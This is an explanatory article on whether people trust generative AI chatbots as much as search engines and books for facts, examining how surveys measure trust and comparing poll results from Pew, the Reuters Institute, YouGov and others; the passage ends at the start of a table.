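# Trust in Generative AI as a Source of Facts, Compared with Search Engines and Books

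## What is being compared, and what does "trust" mean?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to a request. Its best-known form is the chatbot, a system such as ChatGPT or Gemini that answers questions in conversation. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have asked chatbots many of the factual questions they used to type into a search engine or look up in a book, such as how high a mountain is, when a law took effect, or whether a shop opens on Sundays. Pollsters, librarians and education researchers have since tried to find out whether people believe the answers. The question here is whether people who want a fact believe a chatbot as much as a search engine or a book.

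The three sources do quite different things with a question. In 1961 the information scientist Brian Vickery drew a distinction that still helps, and Sundin (2025), in *Theorising notions of searching, (re)sources and evaluation*, retells it with Vickery's own example of a person who asks the height of Mount Everest. One possible reply sends the person to a certain page of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Another is simply a number. The person can judge the encyclopedia by its reputation, but a bare number is hard to judge for anyone who doesn't already know roughly what it should be. (The article happens to prove the point. The height printed in it is 9,002 feet, which is about 20,000 feet too low, and a reader who knew nothing about mountains could not tell from the number alone.)

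### How each source produces an answer

A book is the simplest case. Named people write it, an editor usually reviews it, and a publisher puts a name and a date on it. Everyone who reads the same edition sees the same text. That text may be wrong or out of date, but readers know who is responsible for it.

A search engine, at least in its original form, keeps an index of part of the web and responds to a query with a ranked list of links to pages that other people wrote. The user has to choose among the pages, read them and reconcile them, which some users find tiresome. In *Exploring undercurrents of learning tensions in an LLM-enhanced landscape* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), 20 students at a US university studied one topic with Google and another with ChatGPT. One student complained afterwards that Google had led them through three websites, each with its own explanation.

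Google Search moved away from plain links well before chatbots arrived. Sundin dates the change to 2012, when Google began to show panels of facts beside the results, and to 2016, when it began to show extracts from web pages above them. Both still drew on sources that a reader could identify, but people tended to credit the answer to Google itself.

A chatbot writes its answers using a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word from the words before it. Developers then train the model further to respond usefully to questions. To answer a factual question, the model generates text from patterns it learned in training rather than from a particular page. Li and Sinnamon (2024), in *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, put the same 48 queries to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity every day for a week in June 2023, and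 in most cases the responses to a given query differed from day to day. Those versions are long out of date, but generated text still varies in this way.

Most chatbots can now search the web and write from what the search returns, a method engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. They don't do this for every question. PPC Land, a trade site about online advertising, describes an earlier Google system for developers that scored each request from 0 to 1 for how much fresh web data would help, and by default searched the web when the score reached 0.3. A question about the price of a cryptocurrency would score high, and one about the chemical formula of water would score low. Newer Gemini models make this judgment themselves. A single chatbot may therefore answer one question from its training alone and the next from pages it has just retrieved.

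### Where the search engine and the chatbot merge

An AI summary is an answer that a search engine shows above or among its results, written by the same kind of model that runs a chatbot. Google's version, AI Overviews, had more than a billion users in March 2025, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes newer company documentation on how the system works. The search engine ranks pages for the query as usual, and the language model receives snippets from them. The model may then run several related searches to cover different parts of the question. It writes one answer from this material and adds links to pages that support it.

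AI Overviews have become more like chatbots since 2025, when Google still presented the two as different experiences. In May 2026 Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced that users everywhere could ask a follow-up question from a summary and continue in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which by then had over a billion monthly users. In August, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* that the summary sometimes expands and pushes the ordinary results down the page. Users can't switch the summaries off. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, the most they can do is choose a "Web" filter after each search, which leaves only text links. Full conversations are still a small part of searching. Danny Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, puts AI Mode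 at 6.8% of searches in October, based on data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb.

This makes survey answers hard to interpret. A person who tells a pollster that they trust search engines and distrust AI may have read an AI summary that morning and thought of it as "what Google says." Another may praise ChatGPT for an answer it drew from an ordinary web page. These answers are still useful, because the subject is what people believe, but they are probably better evidence of how people feel about two familiar names than of how they feel about the technologies themselves.

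### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party." The truster expects the other party to do something that matters, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control what happens. Accepting an answer you have just confirmed elsewhere takes no trust, so trusting a source on a factual question means being willing to accept its answer as true without checking it.

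Strictly, Mayer and colleagues' definition covers only a party that the truster sees as acting of its own will, which excludes books and may exclude chatbots. Lee and See, who study how people work with machines, use a broader definition in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. They also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behavior, and this distinction matters for every survey on this subject. People rely on a source of facts when they act on its answer, whatever they say about trusting it.

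Trustworthiness is a property of the source. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence (wanting to do the truster good) and integrity (keeping to principles that the truster accepts), all as the truster perceives them. For facts, ability matters most, and it can be measured by how often the source is right. Benevolence and integrity matter when someone, such as an advertiser, could profit from a slanted answer. Here it is more useful to reserve "trustworthiness" for how much trust a source deserves, because one can then ask whether people's perceptions match it.

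An everyday example shows the difference between trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot on a public holiday whether the pharmacy on her street is open, and it answers that the pharmacy closes at six. Ana doubts this, but the pharmacy is two minutes away, so she walks over. She has relied on the answer while hardly trusting it. Her neighbor Tom gets the same answer and believes it completely, but he has a cold and stays in bed, so he trusts it without relying on it. Neither has learned much about whether chatbots deserve belief on opening hours. Finding out would mean checking, say, a hundred such answers. If 95 were right, Ana was too suspicious, and if only 50 were, Tom was too trusting. A pollster who asked Ana whether she trusts chatbots would record "no," although the company's usage log would show her as a customer.

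Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. To show the harm of overtrust, they cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when an automated navigation system failed. Their example of harmful distrust is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. So when a survey finds high trust in chatbots, we can't tell whether that trust is warranted without a measure of the chatbots' accuracy.

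People also differ in how readily they trust anything. Mayer and colleagues call this the propensity to trust and treat it as a fairly stable trait. Someone who rates their trust in chatbots four out of five may give every source the same rating, which is one good reason to ask the same people about several sources.

### Whom people accept as knowing

These definitions don't go far in explaining why someone would believe one source over another on a particular subject. Patrick Wilson, a librarian and philosopher at Berkeley, took up that question in *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983). He observed that we learn everything beyond our own experience from others, but we don't believe everyone equally. The people we do believe have what he called cognitive authority, which he defined as "influence on one's thoughts that one would consciously recognize as proper." *Cognitive Authority, Expertise, and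 the Conspiracist Mindset* (Blechinger, 2023) describes the main features of the idea. Cognitive authority comes in degrees and is limited to particular subjects, so the same person may carry great weight on car engines and none on medicine. It is also separate from expertise, since an expert can go unrecognized and a crowd can grant authority to someone who knows nothing.

Wilson suggested that readers judge a text by its author, its publication history and whether its content seems plausible. Sundin argues that a chatbot's text has no author in the usual sense and no publication history, so readers can judge it only by its plausibility. That would be worrying, because language models are very good at producing plausible sentences, including wrong ones. But the argument seems too strong, because Wilson also allowed authority to rest on reputation and results, and someone who has checked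 a chatbot's answers fifty times and found them right has results to go on. Links to web pages also restore some of the publication history for readers who follow them, though Sundin expects many to stop at the summary.

Wilson thought of cognitive authority as a relationship between at least two people. Researchers extended the idea to software some time ago. Li and Sinnamon, drawing on earlier work, describe search engines as having already acquired cognitive authority.

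### The same question about Google and Wikipedia

People asked a similar question a generation earlier, when search engines and Wikipedia began to replace or supplement libraries and books. Wikipedia was the harder case because its authors are largely anonymous. In *The Authority of Wikipedia*, Jean Goodwin points out that if we may rely on a statement only when we can judge what its author knows, nobody should ever trust Wikipedia. Yet she consulted it and considered herself a careful thinker. She argues that the contributors' evident passion for the project, and the design that makes it visible, give readers a different kind of reason to trust it. As for search engines, a 2018 eye-tracking study that Sundin cites found that people still trusted Google, but less than they had ten years earlier. Sundin also quotes a Swedish pupil who told a newspaper in 2023 that Google had taken over from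 books and that GPT might be next. This history makes it believable that people can get used to a source without named authors, but the precedent is loose because human beings wrote Wikipedia's articles and anyone can read the record of their edits.

### Terms for surveys and samples

Survey researchers have two main ways to ask about trust. They can have people pick one source or statement from a list (a forced-choice question) or rate how much they trust one source on a scale (a rating question). Either way, the result depends on the base, which is the group counted as 100%. If 40 out of 100 adults use chatbots and 30 of those users trust them, then 75% of users trust chatbots, but only 30% of all adults do, assuming no non-users trust them.

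Survey respondents may come from a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, or from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys. Pollsters draw samples from these panels using quotas, for instance for age and sex.

Researchers often test whether something changes people's minds with a before-and-after study, in which they ask people the same questions before and after an event such as a lesson. A control group answers the same questions without getting the lesson, video or tool under test, so researchers can separate the effect of the lesson, video or tool from anything else that happened in the meantime. A short exposure is a single lesson, video or session with a tool that lasts from minutes to a few hours.

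## How do surveys ask whether people trust a source?

Measured trust depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. Surveys about chatbots, search engines and books mostly use five formats: forced-choice questions, rating questions, scales that combine several questions into one score, questions about which tool people choose for a task, and ratings of an answer people have just read. Percentages that look comparable in a headline may come from different formats or different groups of people.

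### Picking a source from a list

Surveys can compare sources directly with forced-choice questions. In *Pilot Study on Student Public Opinion Regarding GAI*, Lamberti, Kim and Lawrence (2026) asked a handful of students at George Mason University in Virginia two such questions before and after a video. In one, the students had to choose whether generative AI, internet search or neither "provides the most factual information."

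When a survey asks which source people trust more, the answers rank the sources but don't show how much anyone trusts them. If one student thinks Google is right 95 times out of 100 and ChatGPT 90 times, while another thinks Google is right 40 times and ChatGPT 10, both will pick internet search. If a whole class agreed with the first student, the result would be 100% for search and 0% for generative AI, even though everyone trusted ChatGPT to be right 90% of the time.

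The wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. Students who think the two are equally good must choose "Neither", and so must students who think both are bad. "The most factual information" could mean the information that is most often true or the largest amount of factual information. A student who reads it the second way may pick internet search only because the web is so big.

The other question was "What is the most reliable source of factual information?" and the options were people, technology, books, visual media and video games. The answers don't clearly show whether students trust chatbots more than books, because "technology" covers both chatbots and search engines. A student who trusts Google most, then books, then ChatGPT will probably answer "technology," and so will a student who trusts ChatGPT most, then books, then Google, even though they disagree about whether a chatbot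 is better than a book. A student who answers "books" might still trust Google more than any book but rate technology lower because of chatbots.

Even if most students put search above generative AI and books above technology, the two questions don't establish that students rank books first, search second and chatbots third. "Technology" has no fixed meaning, and students may not take "most factual" and "most reliable" to mean the same thing. A question that listed a chatbot, a search engine and a book separately would settle the order.

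Some questions that compare sources allow a tie. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 177* (2025), a survey of US adults, asked people who get news from podcasts whether they trust it more than news from other sources, less, or about the same. But someone who answers "about the same" may trust all news or none of it.

Lamberti and colleagues also had the students choose whether generative AI provides trustworthy or untrustworthy responses. This at least asks about the level of trust, but it offers only two levels. A student who thinks chatbots are right four times out of five could honestly choose either.

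### Rating one source

Rating questions ask how much people trust a source. Pew Research Center asked how much people "trust the information you get from AI summaries in search results," with the options a lot, some, not too much or not at all. *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that, among people who had come across such summaries, 53% trusted them at least some, including 6% who trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or no trust in them. It is hard to tell whether 53% is high unless the same people also rate another source, such as ordinary search results or an encyclopedia, on the same scale.

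Answers also depend on what people are asked to trust the source to do. Morning Consult asks whether people trust an AI brand "to do the right thing" (*AI Trust Report 2026*, 2026), which is closer to a question about benevolence and integrity than about ability. Someone who thinks Google gets nearly every fact right but dislikes how it handles personal data could reasonably answer "not much." Figures from this question therefore aren't directly comparable with Pew's, which are about facts.

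### How the base changes the result

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford ran one of the largest surveys of this kind, reported in *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025). In June and July 2025, the polling company YouGov asked about 2,000 people from opt-in panels in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) how much they "trust or distrust" 13 chatbots and other AI tools.

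ChatGPT came first, with 29% of all respondents trusting it. Another 23% neither trusted nor distrusted it, 17% distrusted it, 5% didn't know, and 27% had never heard of it. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) The same answers give a trust figure of 40% among people who had heard of ChatGPT (29 out of 73) and 63% among those who either trusted or distrusted it (29 out of 46).

The tools also compare differently when the percentages are based only on people who had heard of each tool, rather than on all respondents. The table shows both sets of figures for the four best-known tools. Net trust is the percentage who trust a tool minus the percentage who distrust it. The figures for people who had heard of a tool are approximate because they come from dividing the published percentages.

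| Tool | Never heard of it | Trust it, all respondents | Trust it, those who had heard of it | Net trust, all respondents | Net trust, those who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27% | 29% | 40% | +12 | +16 |
| Google Gemini | 50% | 18% | 36% | +7 | +14 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68% | 12% | 38% | +5 | +16 |
| Meta AI | 54% | 12% | 26% | −4 | −9 |

Among all respondents, ChatGPT leads Gemini by 11 points, but among people who know the tools it leads by about 4. Copilot is far behind ChatGPT in the first comparison and nearly level in the second. Most of ChatGPT's lead over Gemini and Copilot therefore comes from being better known. Meta AI's low score has little to do with how well known it is, because even people who know it tend to distrust it. The second comparison isn't the true ranking either, since people who have heard of Copilot may follow technology more closely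 than people who know only ChatGPT. For little-known tools, the calculation is too imprecise to be useful. Only 3% of respondents trusted Claude, and 93% had never heard of it. Dividing 3 by the remaining 7 gives 43%, but rounding alone could put the real figure anywhere between 33% and 54%.

Simon and colleagues also report a "trust gap", with more people trusting the news than ChatGPT in every country surveyed except Argentina. In the US, 36% trusted the news and 27% trusted ChatGPT. But everyone has heard of the news, while only 73% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. Among those who had, about 37% trusted it, so the gap disappears. It nearly disappears in France as well, but remains large in Denmark, Japan and the UK. In Denmark, 72% trusted the news, while about 41% of those who had heard of ChatGPT trusted it. People who have heard of ChatGPT may also differ from others in how much they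 trust the news, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

The 29% who trusted ChatGPT and the 50% who trusted AI summaries are shares of different groups. Simon and colleagues asked about trust in summaries only if people had seen one in the past week, which was 54% of the sample. Half of that group is 27% of the whole sample, almost the same share as trusted ChatGPT. Comparing 29% with 50% directly is misleading because it makes people seem to trust generative AI far more when it is part of a search engine.

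This doesn't prove that people trust the two equally. Nobody knows what the other 46% would have said about summaries, and 19% of the whole sample weren't sure whether they had seen one. Having seen a summary in the past week is also a much stricter condition than having heard of ChatGPT. To compare them fairly, a pollster would have to ask recent users of both.

The group a percentage is based on also matters for questions about use. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 86% of chatbot users said they use chatbots to search for information, but this was 42% of all adults, because only about half of adults use chatbots.

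### Neutral answers, "don't know" and net trust

Some surveys offer a middle option for people with no strong view. The Reuters Institute's question had one, and Pew's did not. Among Americans who had seen AI summaries, Simon and colleagues at the Reuters Institute found that 49% trusted them and 24% distrusted them, while Pew found 53% with at least some trust and 46% with little or none. The trust figures are close, but Pew's negative figure is nearly twice as high. A likely reason is that people who would have chosen the middle option chose "not too much" in Pew's survey. The comparison is not a clean test of this, because the surveys also differed in sampling, dates and base. Pew's scale also runs from no trust to a lot of trust, while the Reuters Institute's runs from distrust to trust. Having little trust in a source is milder than distrusting it, so reporting Pew's 46% as "distrust"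 would overstate the result.

*What Needs Attention?* (2025), a survey of software developers, offered "I'm not sure" as a separate option from the neutral midpoint, so that people who didn't know would not be counted as neutral. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) does the same with students. Someone who has asked a chatbot hundreds of questions and found its answers mixed in quality belongs at the midpoint, while someone who has never used one belongs under "not sure." Without that option, the second person will probably skip the question or guess.

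People do choose "not sure" when a survey offers it. When Pew Research Center asked how often people come across AI summaries, 13% said they weren't sure. Pew then asked about trust only among people who said they had seen summaries. The 53% figure for trust therefore leaves out everyone who couldn't tell whether the text at the top of the page came from AI, and they may well be among the people most likely to believe it without question.

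Net trust, the share of people who trust a source minus the share who distrust it, doesn't show how many people have taken a side. If the 23% who were neutral about ChatGPT had been forced to choose and had split evenly, trust would have risen from 29% to about 40%, but net trust would have stayed at +12. A net score of zero could mean that everyone is neutral or that the public is evenly split. For AI summaries, net trust was +8 in the UK, where 40% trusted them and 32% distrusted them. It was +45 in Argentina, although fewer people there had taken a side (61%, against 72% in the UK).

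### Scales made of several questions

Psychologists prefer to ask several questions and average the answers, because one oddly worded question can skew the result. In the widely used Trust in Automation Scale, people rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "The system is reliable," from 1 to 7. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested this scale and also made a version with three statements, since 12 are too many for a study that measures trust repeatedly. They cite a review that counted 30 scales for trust in technology, along with many single questions, each made up for one study.

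A trust score that averages several ratings can hide whether people expect a source to get facts right. *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether AI will produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe and secure to use, then averaged the three ratings. Someone who gives accuracy a 5 and the other two a 2 gets the same score of 3 as someone who gives accuracy a 1 and the other two a 4, even though only the first would trust a chatbot on the height of a mountain.

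Some scales are broader. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) started with 14 statements covering five aspects of trust: competence, benevolence, integrity, warmth and emotional understanding, and transparency, which included whether the system gives traceable sources. In a pilot survey, the answers fell into three groups instead of five, so respondents did not divide trust up quite as the theory did. Scales like this suit research on what trust in AI consists of, but questions about warmth are a distraction when comparing a chatbot with a search engine or a book, because they make little sense for something like an atlas.

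It is also uncertain whether trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024), 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated them on the Trust in Automation Scale. Factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together, sorted the statements into two groups, one for trust and one for distrust. McGrath and colleagues found much the same. If this is right, a person can hold a fair amount of both, for instance by relying on a chatbot for capital cities while being suspicious of the company that runs it. Net trust, which subtracts distrust from trust, would then wrongly treat the two as opposites.

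### Choosing a tool, and judging a single answer

Surveys can also ask which tool people use or prefer for a particular task. Pew Research Center asked "Which do you prefer for getting news?" and included search engines and AI chatbots among nine options. Respondents saw only the options they used at least rarely, so people who avoid chatbots had no chance to choose another source over them. More importantly, people may prefer a chatbot for reasons other than trust, such as because it is quick or free, or saves them from opening several tabs.

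Questions about preference measure something closer to reliance than to trust, and people can rely more on a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports a study in which students thought aloud while judging answers from AI and from human experts, and were then interviewed. The students trusted the experts more but relied more on AI, partly because of social barriers to asking an expert.

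People's answers to ordinary trust questions can also reflect convenience. When Simon and colleagues asked people why they trusted AI summaries, many mentioned speed. One person trusted them "because it's fast and saves me time." Speed is a good reason to use a source, but it isn't evidence that the source is accurate.

The last format avoids some of these problems by showing people an actual answer. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, participants read a response to a search and rated from 1 to 7 whether it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The researchers reversed the bias score, averaged the five ratings, and also asked whether people would share the response with a friend interested in the topic. Because participants judge a specific text, they don't have to guess what the pollster means by "AI," and researchers can change one feature of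 the text, such as its links, to see what difference it makes. But a reader who doesn't know the right answer can judge only how plausible the text seems. The ratings also don't show where that reader would have looked for the fact outside the experiment, or whether the same words would have been rated higher in a book.

### Whether the wording changes the result

The cleanest way to test whether a question's wording affects the answers is to randomly give different groups different versions of it. Any difference in the answers beyond chance must then come from the wording. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), participants read a short story about a decision at work, such as how to evaluate an employee in a call center. The decision-maker was a human or a machine with one of six names: an algorithm, an automated system, artificial intelligence, a computer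 program, a robot or a sophisticated statistical model. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to do the job well. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a later study of AI labels, the name changed how fair and trustworthy people found the system. The experiment was about management decisions and did not include the names "chatbot" or "search engine." Still, if the name can change ratings of the same decision, calling a source "ChatGPT," "AI" or "AI summaries" can probably change ratings of the same fact.

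*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment with a probability sample of 3,861 people, in which labeling content as AI-generated made people think it less accurate but had limited broader effects. The experiment tested labels, not survey questions, but a pollster who writes "AI" into a question about a search result is in effect adding a label. People might well rate the same summary higher if the question called it "what Google says."

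People also picture different things when they see the word "AI". In 2026 Pew Research Center asked US adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots and science fiction and 3% named search engines. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the survey firm Second Raven asked 500 US adults whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and half agreed that they do. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Among people who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed, compared with 31% of those who had also considered society. The firm did not assign people to think about either kind of effect, so those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention society. The question was also about benefits, not facts. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*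 (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a wider review that "trust in AI" is not one thing and varies with the system, the person and the context.

Even when the products are identical, it matters whether a question asks about the respondent or about other people. A confident user may well think that a chatbot is fine for her but risky for her classmates. Participants in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) compared pairs of products and said which they would be more likely to trust for themselves and which would probably produce better output for most users. In a follow-up study, the researchers gave each group only one of these questions so that answering one could not influence the other.

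### Whether trust scores predict what people do

Researchers usually test trust scales against what people say they would do. In each of two studies, McGrath and colleagues gave 270 Americans short stories about AI systems. In one story, an AI assistant had previously helped the reader choose a phone plan. Some people read that the plan worked well, and others that it had poor reception and too little data. Average trust on the 12-statement scale was 5.0 out of 7 in the good version and 3.4 in the bad one, so scores on the scale depended on how well the system performed. The researchers then asked people whether they would follow the system's next recommendation. For the phone assistant, the version of the story, people's general readiness to trust and their age, sex and education together explained 42% of the variation in these intentions. Adding the trust scores raised this to 73%. In two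 further studies, the three-statement version of the scale predicted intentions similarly.

That is a strong result, but people gave both answers minutes apart, on the same questionnaire, about a hypothetical situation. Someone who has just rated a system as reliable is unlikely to then say they would ignore it. The test shows that the scale agrees with stated intentions, but it didn't measure real behavior.

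Researchers have to watch people make decisions to measure their behavior. In the preliminary experiment for *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people make an initial decision, see the AI's prediction, and can then change their answer. The paper compares how often people switch to the AI's answer with how much trust they reported after the previous problem. Earlier studies it cites found that a person's general propensity to trust did not predict reliance, so a survey of how trusting people are in general probably can't replace one that names the chatbot.

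Other researchers measure trust with a game from economics. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) asked participants to rate whether the AI's information was correct, then had them play a game for money. Each participant had 100 points and could send any number of them to the AI, which received three times as many and decided how many to return. Participants could gain points or lose everything they sent, and the number they sent was the measure of trust. The game records real behavior with something at stake, but it tests whether people expect an AI to share, which has little to do with whether its factual answers are correct.

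Whether people check a source's answers is a closer measure of how much they trust it for facts. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) used this idea in a live question-answering experiment, predicting that people who trust an answer will check its citations less. In the survey by Simon and colleagues, however, 46% of people who trusted AI summaries said they always or often click through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. Simon and colleagues suggest that people may follow links to learn more rather than to verify the answer, or that people who click come to trust the summaries because the sources support them. People who distrust a summary may also just scroll past it. The clicking was self-reported, so people who want to seem careful may have overstated it.

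## Does the public trust chatbots as much as search engines?

No, polls find that far more people trust search engines than chatbots. In 2026, YouGov asked people in 19 countries about both search engines and AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Among Americans who look for information online, 70% trust a search engine and 28% trust an AI assistant, according to Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*. In Great Britain, the figures are 77% and 31%, according to STM Agency's *What YouGov’s Search and AI Report Tells Us About Online Discovery* (2026).

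In the US, AI assistants ranked just above social media for trust, while maps and navigation apps, at 76%, ranked above search engines. People who already search with AI think better of it, but only 49% of Britons in that group trust AI assistants.

### Where the YouGov figures come from

YouGov's public pages describe the study, but the trust percentages are only in its downloadable reports, so the figures above come from trade publications. YouGov's *How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026) reports an American sample of 2,000 adults, and its *Where do AI assistants fit into today’s search journey* lists Great Britain and 18 other markets. STM Agency and Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines* give identical British percentages. The American percentages come only from Greg Jarboe's Search Engine Journal article on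 a YouGov livestream and the report behind it.

None of the three accounts includes the question or the answer options, so the 28% may include people who trust AI "somewhat" or only those who trust it a lot. That difference could change the figure a good deal. The gap between the two sources is more reliable, provided YouGov asked about both in the same way, as pollsters normally do.

Jarboe ranks the US last of the 19 markets for trust in AI search, which fits the slightly higher percentage in Britain. He also writes that search engines have their widest lead in the US, which can't be right, because the lead is 42 points there and 46 in Britain.

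A German survey found a similar gap on a narrower subject, whom people trust when deciding what to buy. Ketchum's *Wie KI die Sichtbarkeit von Marken neu definiert* (2026), an infographic by a public relations agency, reports answers that 1,070 members of YouGov's panel gave in early February 2026. Friends and family came first with 76%, followed by search engines with 47% and AI systems with 18%. Ketchum claims in its heading that trust is shifting to AI, which a single survey can't show. In all three countries, roughly two and a half times as many people trust search engines as trust AI. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because YouGov supplied the respondents each time.

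People's habits match the ranking. When they want to ask a specific question, 69% of American online searchers start with a search engine and 16% with AI. In Britain the split is 67% to 21%. The lead is larger for shopping, where 62% of Americans start their product research on a search engine and 4% with AI. Habit and convenience explain some of this, since many people type a question into the browser's address bar and get a search engine without choosing one. Among British people who search with AI, 28% also use it to verify something they found elsewhere.

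Some of the trust in search engines, in both countries, is probably trust in the AI summaries they now show.

### Trust among people who use AI for facts

The Reuters Institute's newest survey seems at first to contradict YouGov's. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), YouGov polled the six countries of the 2025 report plus Australia, Finland and Norway. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each country from 14 August to 28 September, with quotas for age, gender, region, education and political leaning, according to fg-zettelkasten's page of research notes on the report, also titled *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026).

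*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that, across nine countries, 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. The share was 76% for advice and 72% for news.

These percentages leave out everyone who avoids chatbots because they don't believe them. In the six original countries, 18% of respondents had used AI for factual questions in the past week. If three quarters of them trusted the answers, then about 14% of all respondents, or one in seven, had recently asked AI for a fact and trusted the answer. This is approximate because the 75% covers nine countries and the 18% covers six. These figures don't show whether the other six in seven would trust AI's answers. YouGov's 28% and 31% include people who rarely or never use chatbots, so they don't contradict the 75%.

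Users who trust AI don't necessarily trust it more than other sources. When Simon and his co-authors asked people why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and 56% chose the ability to ask in ordinary language and follow up. Only 21% said they get more reliable information from it than from other sources. The last result is the closest to a comparison with search engines or books, and it is consistent with YouGov's ranking.

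The 75% can't be compared with the 29% who trusted ChatGPT in 2025, because the earlier question named a product and was put to all respondents. The 2025 and 2026 surveys are comparable on use, but only in the six countries that took part in both. Even there, the researchers treat differences of two points or less as meaningless because they did not use a probability sample.

### AI summaries and chatbot news in the United States

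Pew Research Center has a better sample and has asked its main question twice. From 24 to 30 August 2026, it surveyed 5,166 US adults from its American Trends Panel. Reed (2026), in *Methodology*, describes the panel as randomly selected, which makes this a probability sample. Pew asked how often people come across AI summaries in search results, then repeated its 2025 question about trust to those who had seen them.

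*Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 58% of people who had seen the summaries had at least some trust in them, up from 53% a year earlier. If the 2025 survey was about the same size, this five-point rise is small but too large to put down to chance. The share who find the summaries extremely or very useful rose by a similar amount, from a fifth in 2025 to a quarter. Another 51% find them somewhat useful, and 24% find them not too useful or not useful at all.

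The share of adults who said they saw summaries at least rarely also grew, from 74% in 2025 to 83% in 2026. Assuming Pew asked everyone who saw summaries about trust, the share of all adults who see them and trust them at least somewhat rose from about 39% to about 48%. Roughly half of that rise comes from more people seeing summaries, and the rest from greater trust among those who do. Eddy notes that people may be seeing more summaries, noticing them more, or both.

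People may well trust AI summaries more than AI assistants because the summaries appear in search engines, but comparing Pew's 58% for summaries with YouGov's 28% for assistants and 70% for search engines can't establish this. Pew's figure includes people who have only "some" trust, and YouGov's answer options are unknown. Pew also asked only people who had seen a summary, whereas YouGov's percentages cover online searchers whether or not they use AI.

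Chatbots do much worse as a source of news, where people have many established alternatives. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults in the August survey got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. Only 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. Seven in ten adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, and *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that they often do so to check whether a story is true. This is a good sign that they trust search engines, because people don't usually check a doubtful story against a source they trust even less.

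Among Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57% say they at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate. These users make up 35% of adults, so about one adult in five reports this. According to Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter that summarizes AI news, Pew also found that 29% of chatbot news users find it easy to tell what is true in that news, 36% find it difficult and 34% aren't sure.

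The 57% doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong, because people can report only the mistakes they notice. A careful reader of a fairly accurate chatbot may report more errors than a careless reader of a less accurate one. We also can't tell whether 57% is unusual without answers to the same question about search engines or newspapers. But the figure does show that many people keep using a source for news after noticing what they believe are mistakes in it.

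Bitkom, a German association of digital companies, got a similar result with a different method, a telephone survey of 1,156 people aged 16 and over. AIDAQ's *Internet search is changing* reports that among those who use AI for searching, 42% said it had given them wrong or invented information, and 57% said they check its answers. For AI summaries, Euro Security's *Internet search in transition* reports from the same survey that 22% had found errors, 43% click on the search results to form their own opinion, and 24% often use the summary without looking at the results.

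### Why the percentages for users run from 44% to 76%

Trust levels vary widely even when surveys measure them only among users, as two more surveys show. In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, a separate and larger international survey, 44% of people who use chatbots for news trusted AI-generated news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. In September 2025 the consumer organization Which? had the research firm Yonder survey 4,189 UK adults online, and 51% of them used AI tools to search. Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* gives two separate measures of trust for these users.

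| Who answered | What they rated | Share who trust it | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
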